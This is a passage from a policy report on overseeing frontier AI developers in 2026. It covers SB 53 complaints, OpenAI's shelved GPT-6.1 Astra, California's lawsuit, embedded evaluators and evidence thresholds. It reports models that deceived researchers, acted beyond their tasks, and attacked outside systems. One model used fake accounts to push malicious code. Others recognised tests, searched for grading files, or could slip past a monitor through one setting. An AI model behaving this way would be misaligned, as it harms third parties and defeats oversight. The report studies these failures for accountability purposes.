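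A second set of allegations followed on 14 September and concerned a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company said it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk:

- offensive cyber abilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
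- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI would place a model in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk, and each tier had its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying safety documents gave a tier for any of the risks. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

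OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest category, for cybersecurity. The company calls that policy the foundation of its safety work and says the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This is a reasonable defence for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a rating under a different name. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had promised to publish them. The attorney general could find out with a request that is small for a corporate investigation, asking only for the assessments of three models.

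As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced a decision on either complaint, almost ten months after the first and 12 weeks after the second. His office may be working on them privately. When it announced its subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, it added that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It may also have prioritized the breach, which was more serious than a missing label and easier to explain to a judge.

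The delay still weakens the case for disclosure backed by enforcement. The Midas Project had already identified and explained the alleged violation, using public documents. If the state takes this long over a complaint that needs so little investigation, developers may conclude that they can ignore parts of their frameworks. Strict enforcement would have a drawback too, because developers write the frameworks themselves. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune. A company penalized for breaking a precise promise therefore has a reason to make its next one vaguer.

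### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These faults affected the model's main selling point, because OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

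OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said publicly that the model OpenAI shelved had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts who made the final decision, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, took part.

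This was the quickest of the four responses. The people who found the problem worked for OpenAI, which could stop the launch, and it acted before any customer had used the model. The case is also evidence against the prediction that a developer will ignore a bad test result unless somebody can punish it for doing so.

But OpenAI probably gave up less by this decision than it would by many other safety decisions. In the earlier worked example, the developer released a model after an alarm because it would bear only 5% of the harm. An agent that deceives its users and opens their apps without permission mostly harms paying customers, so OpenAI would have borne a larger share. OpenAI also had a new model to sell in the meantime, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI would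 find it harder to cancel a model that was pleasant to use but unusually good at helping strangers make pathogens.

Outside pressure may have helped too. By the time OpenAI confirmed the decision, California had opened its investigation, the European Commission had talked about recalling models, and the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the law. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much any of this affected the decision.

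Outsiders could confirm that the model did not go on sale, but they could check little else. OpenAI does not appear to have published the full test results or the exact standard that the model missed. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments only at release, so a cancelled launch can leave the public with less information than an ordinary one. GPT-6.2 Astra later did well in Gray Swan's tests, but no comparable figure for GPT-6.1 is public.

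Cancelling a launch also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to a research model it had never released. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for its own work, California would receive only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026, nearly four months after the company disclosed it. He had announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, when he called the matter "a top priority for our office" (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

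The suit relies on laws much older than the AI industry. On its first page, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by promising secure, closely monitored tests, and that it endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's complaint.

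These laws let the state ask for more than SB 53's fines. It can ask a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. If a judge agreed, California's score for consequences on the accountability cube would rise from 2 to 3.

The fines could be small or enormous. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it is suing both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its commercial company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of them, the total would be

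80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. The state has also asked for the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly and for any profits from the alleged violations.

The investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure did not. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. However, the office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. An official who can legally demand documents may therefore still have to go to court to get them,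 whereas an embedded evaluator might have found the same records in days.

OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It says it is working on a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). There is some evidence that other labs do face it. METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Anthropic's four incidents also show that OpenAI is not alone. Comparing that number with OpenAI's 80 would be misleading, because the companies may count incidents differently and OpenAI's total number of tests is not public.

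No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December. The suit has not yet forced OpenAI to change anything, and the company had announced its main fixes in August. The suit's largest effect so far may be on other developers, which now know that a state can sue over a breach that its AI safety law did not require them to report.

Florida had already used general law against OpenAI over a different danger. On 1 June 2026 it sued the company and Altman for allegedly ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT knowing that it harmed users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims for defective products, negligence and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry an executive more than a fine on the company. The two suits give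 some support to the view of Bommasani and colleagues that existing authorities may be able to address some of the dangers that disclosure uncovers. But both began after the alleged harm, and neither depended on a regulator testing a model before release.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who had the information | Who could act | Delay | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
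| Warnings before the breach | OpenAI's engineers and executives | OpenAI's executives | About two months from the May traffic to the July audit | The breach happened; OpenAI then announced new controls |
| Midas Project's complaints | Anyone who read OpenAI's public documents | California's attorney general | Almost ten months since the first complaint | No public decision |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | OpenAI | Short enough to prevent an October launch | OpenAI cancelled the model and released a successor |
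| California's lawsuit | The attorney general, in part | The attorney general, through a court | 118 days from disclosure to lawsuit | Case pending; more than 80 incidents revealed |

In every case, at least some of the information reached somebody with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's executives had similar authority over the tests in the spring and the launch in the autumn, but they responded very differently. In the spring they had a general warning and a deadline, while in September they had specific test results, a public scandal and a product that customers might have disliked. Any of these differences could explain the change, and so could a sincere effort to learn from the breach. Neither the two employees nor the Midas Project had a right to a reasoned reply, so the people they warned could drop the matter without explaining why.

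The four public cases cannot show how often warnings work, because they are a selected sample. All four concern OpenAI, two concern the same breach, and they became public because somebody leaked, complained or sued. A developer that quietly fixes a fault after a bad test leaves outsiders little to study. For example, the public knows that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay only because the committee's chair testified about it in a lawsuit. Failures can stay hidden too, as the gap between 27 and 80 incidents shows. To measure how developers treat warnings, an overseer would need a complete list of each company's incidents and internal alarms, including what happened after each one. California alleges that OpenAI has refused to give it even the details of the incidents.

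## Whether power over a developer costs an overseer access and candour

Giving an overseer more power over a developer could reduce what the overseer learns. A complete record of the developer's incidents and internal alarms would have to come from the developer and its staff, who may not want to give it to someone who can punish them. For example, an engineer may say less to an official who can fine the company. A company that lets an evaluator in voluntarily can also ask the evaluator to leave.

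Some loss of information may be worth accepting. In the earlier worked example, the test caught 80% of dangerous models. The average loss was 20 units if the developer ignored the alarms and 7.4 if a supervisor halted every model that set one off. Suppose that the supervisor's power makes the developer so guarded that the test catches only a share *d* of dangerous models, while the rate of false alarms stays at 10%. The average loss is then

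1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − *d*) + 30 × (0.02*d* + 0.098) = 22.94 − 19.4*d*.

This is below 20 if *d* is more than about 15%, so a supervisor could lose most of its information and still do better than a well-informed evaluator whom the developer ignores. If the developer would have held back half of the flagged models anyway, the evaluator's loss falls to 13.7, and the supervisor has to catch at least 48% of dangerous models to do better. The case for a power to intervene therefore depends on how much candour an overseer would lose by having it, and other industries provide some evidence on this.

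### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts remove the names and publish what others could learn from.

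FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way and record it. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the person meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
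- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

Harsh penalties in an industry need not stop people from reporting mistakes. NASA has received more than two million reports, even though the FAA kept its power to ground pilots throughout. NASA cannot impose the penalties itself, and people who report honest mistakes usually face no penalty. The reports can't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report, and their number doesn't prove that flying became safer.

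An AI version would be harder to run. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and readers might recognise an unnamed company from an account of agents breaking out of a hacking test. AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They have more reason to fear their employer than a regulator, and a regulator's promise not to punish them would do little to ease that fear.

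### Banks that have no choice

Bank supervisors receive confidential information from companies they can punish. Federal law allows examiners to examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot end the arrangement without ceasing to be a national bank.

The law also gives a bank less reason to fear that a frank answer to its supervisor will end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. The bank can show its supervisor confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else, and supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks secret.

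A legal right to information can get an overseer documents and answers, but it doesn't make a company offer the least flattering interpretation of them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors learned enough to issue dozens of findings, yet they accepted the bank's mild description of its failed liquidity tests.

The secrecy used in banking would not suit every overseer. An official who can order changes has less need for publicity, but an evaluator with no formal powers may have no other way to put pressure on a developer.

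### Auditors whom the polluter did not choose

An overseer can also become less candid because it depends on the company it checks. Two years of evidence on this come from Gujarat, where the law required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the others under the old rules. In the first group:

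1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Technical staff made "back-checks", returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, where plants hired their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new rules, where plants did not hire them, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

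The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the Board was most likely to punish. The Board had the same powers over both groups, so those powers cannot explain why one group of auditors was more honest, though they probably explain why the plants responded to honest audits.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Repeating a reading from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model deceives its developer. Still, the result is a reason to worry about laws such as Illinois's, which bars fees that depend on an audit's conclusion but lets the developer choose its auditor. A developer that disliked the conclusion could hire another auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues note that even an independent auditor may believe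 that future work, or continued access, depends on favourable findings.

Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified AI evaluators. Pooled payment and back-checks would be easier to copy.

### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators at AI companies face both problems, because their access is voluntary and staff may not feel free to talk to them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did.

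Some evidence already suggested that working inside a company helps evaluators. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which could then escape monitoring. An evaluator who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed this.

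METR had less freedom during its next visit. In July and August, it spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another research group, investigating the Hugging Face breach. The two groups could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more lasting arrangement that the company gave METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

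Two assessments that METR published in November show how valuable this access is. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, called it plausible that the speed-up had passed that figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

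METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain when they rested on redacted evidence. So an evaluator with no power to punish Anthropic published an unwelcome finding, but other experts could not fully check it.

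Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having claimed "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR depends less on its hosts for money than the Gujarat auditors did. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. The consulting firm Accenture has closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

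### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

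The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. A dash means the terms are unclear.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish | What the developer may redact | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Its findings, without a company veto | Sensitive information in agreed categories, as judged by Anthropic | METR, from money it raises |
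| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | METR, from money it raises |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, some internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing |
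| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work as it progresses | – | – |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a power to stop a training run or a release. None of the five arrangements appears to give the evaluator that power.

Transluce acknowledges that its terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work with access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

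The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. A research model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public.

Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release. It can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. This is probably the most useful term in any of the agreements. But the committee doesn't appear to have any duty to reply in public, so outsiders may never learn what it decided.

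Apollo's team of six will stay for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thinks the agreements do not keep Altman's promise. He is most sceptical about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and compares its role to contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

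More than 100 researchers and practitioners had set out what they thought evaluators needed two months before the agreements, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their open letter lists five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent of the company, has no other significant business with it and controls its own report.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements.
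3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without the company filtering what they say. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security and privacy.
4. The company cannot retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding survives such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

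OpenAI clearly meets the second condition in part, because it has chosen four organisations with different specialities, but its terms fall well short of the fifth. Anthropic comes closer on access, but it still decides what counts as sensitive. A consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI might also struggle to meet the first condition. The letter contains no request for power to stop a model, so a company could meet all five conditions and still ignore what the evaluators found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

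### Staff who want to talk to an evaluator

Conversations with staff can reveal problems that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor keeps failing, and the evaluator would then know which logs to request. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves near evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

OpenAI's rules add to this risk. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

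Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list.

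The earlier accountability cube gave an embedded evaluator 3 out of 3 for discussion, on the assumption that companies would keep their promises. An evaluator who may question only approved employees should score closer to 2.

An employee who ignores such rules could lose their job. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing information with METR. A developer has a legitimate interest in controlling who passes confidential material to outsiders, especially to an organisation that also works inside a competitor. But METR's job is to find safety problems, and other employees may now be afraid to tell it anything a manager has not approved. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and whether they had a safe way to raise it first.

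California's whistleblower rules would not clearly protect someone in that position. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish an employee for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, and must tell one of these people:

- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
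- a colleague who is also covered by the rules and has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list does not include outside evaluators. The rules also cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds a consumer product and notices a dangerous fault might not qualify, and an evaluator employed by METR probably would not either. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

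The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to dismiss the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

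Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of people and bodies to whom SB 53 protects employees' disclosures. An engineer could then take a safety concern to an evaluator such as METR without first deciding whether it was serious enough for the attorney general.

### Whether sanctions are the cause

Lacking formal power has not given evaluators full access. OpenAI's evaluators cannot fine the company or halt a model, yet the company restricted which models they may write about and which employees they may question. This suggests that fear of an evaluator's powers is not the main reason developers hold back.

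But a developer may also fear that evidence will reach someone else who can punish it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court can order an outside investigator to hand over its work. A federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. California was suing OpenAI, so the company had an obvious reason to be careful about what evaluators wrote down, even though the evaluators could not punish it themselves.

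This danger is greater when access is voluntary. A company that invites evaluators in creates evidence that others could use against it, while a rival that refuses faces less of that risk. Charnock and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from taking part or from granting deep access. They suggest that developers could negotiate exit clauses, which would let them withdraw before an evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company stop an assessment that had found something important.

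A law that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of refusing. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. The Gujarat experiment suggests that any such law should specify who chooses and pays the auditors, as well as whether developers must admit them.

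The trade-off between power and access therefore seems to arise mainly because access is voluntary. An evaluator working under contract faces it, because a developer could cancel the contract rather than let an outsider halt its models. A bank examiner can both investigate and penalise a bank, because the bank cannot refuse entry.

Compulsory access would do less to make staff candid, because engineers may still fear being blamed for mistakes and managers can still choose their words carefully. Aviation regulators addressed this by protecting people who promptly report honest errors while keeping penalties for deliberate violations. An AI law could do the same for individual engineers and reserve its largest fines for companies that conceal a problem or punish the person who reported it.

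## How strong safety evidence must be before an overseer acts

Compulsory access and legal protection for staff would improve an overseer's evidence about a model, but some doubt would remain. The overseer would still have to decide how likely danger must be before it holds the model back. That depends on how harmful it would be to hold back a safe model compared with allowing a dangerous one.

### The decision rule

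Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model is released, and *C* the cost of delay. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Holding it costs *C* whether or not it is dangerous, assuming that the developer uses the time to make it safe. The overseer should therefore hold the model when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

In the earlier worked example, the harm would be 1,000 units and a delay would lose 30, so the threshold for acting is a 3% risk. The original alarm raised a model's estimated risk from 2% to about 14%, well above that threshold.

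Now suppose that the test still catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 60% of safe ones instead of 10%. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 588 | 392 | 980 |
| Total | 604 | 396 | 1,000 |

An alarm now raises the estimated risk only to 16/604, or about 2.6%. Releasing a flagged model has an expected loss of about 26 units, while holding it has a loss of 30, so even an overseer with the power to halt any model should allow the release. If it held every flagged model, its average loss would be about 22 units, compared with 20 if it ignored the test.

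The break-even false-alarm rate *f* is the one at which an alarm raises the risk to exactly 3%:

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.98*f*) = 0.03, so *f* ≈ 53%.

An overseer can judge evidence that isn't a formal test, such as a staff warning, the same way, by asking how much more often it would appear with a dangerous model than with a safe one. To raise the estimated risk from 2% to 3%, the evidence must be about 1.5 times as common with dangerous models. The original alarm exceeded that, at eight times as common, but the one with many false alarms fell short, at 1.3 times.

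Disagreements about how much evidence is enough may really be about the size of the harm. If the harm were 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.3%, and an overseer should hold every model in the example without testing any of them. The bank supervisors who felt they needed "ironclad" assessments of Silicon Valley Bank were using a threshold close to 100%. The rule would justify a threshold that high only if acting too early would do nearly as much harm as the bank's collapse.

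### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The rule requires an estimate of the risk, and one recent estimate, since revised, gives some idea of how good the evidence is. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of a catastrophe from their company's misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" because its models had attacked outside systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

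Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic promised METR deeper access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after the company commented.

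Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

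An overseer who accepted METR's best guess in July would have had little reason to halt those models. But it would have had much less reason to clear their successors than to clear the models themselves, because a safety argument based on limited ability gets weaker as models improve. Those limits are also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

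An overseer who saw only the public report, without the withheld examples, would probably have underestimated the risk. Illinois officials could make the same mistake when they receive redacted audits.

In May, METR had also accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's without accepting that Anthropic had established it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

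### Models that recognise a test

One reason to doubt good test results is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to evaluators and act otherwise after release. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, propose using game theory to check for this problem. A deceptive model has an incentive to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so good behaviour is weak evidence of safety unless the model can't tell when it is being tested.

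*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, November 2025) reported that the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would be used to grade them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it, which suggests that some models behaved well because they thought they were being tested.

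Evaluators may disagree about what a better result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training would be a reason to release a newer model, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, that would be a reason to distrust the result.

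Evaluation awareness damages clean results more than alarms. Take the original test, with its 10% false-alarm rate, and suppose that dangerous models recognise it so often that it catches only 20% of them instead of 80%:

| Share of dangerous models caught | Risk after an alarm | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

The alarm is still just strong enough to justify holding the model. The clean result lowered the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, so it provides almost no reassurance.

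A small number of runs would leave doubt even if no model recognised the test. If the model had behaved well in all 43 of AISI's runs, it might still misbehave in as many as 7% of similar runs (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This uncertainty matters because a popular agent may carry out millions of tasks.

Evaluators can partly get around this problem by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that this is how researchers learned much of what they know about models that deliberately underperform in tests. It recommends minimum standards to preserve readable reasoning, because competition may push developers towards designs without it.

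### Problems that arise before release

A test of the finished model also misses what happens during training and inside the company. It would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several mistakes that such a test would miss, which Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents work with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

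Anthropic had also often let grading during training affect its models' written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting deception. Evaluators testing the model at launch might miss the damage because they would be relying on the same reasoning.

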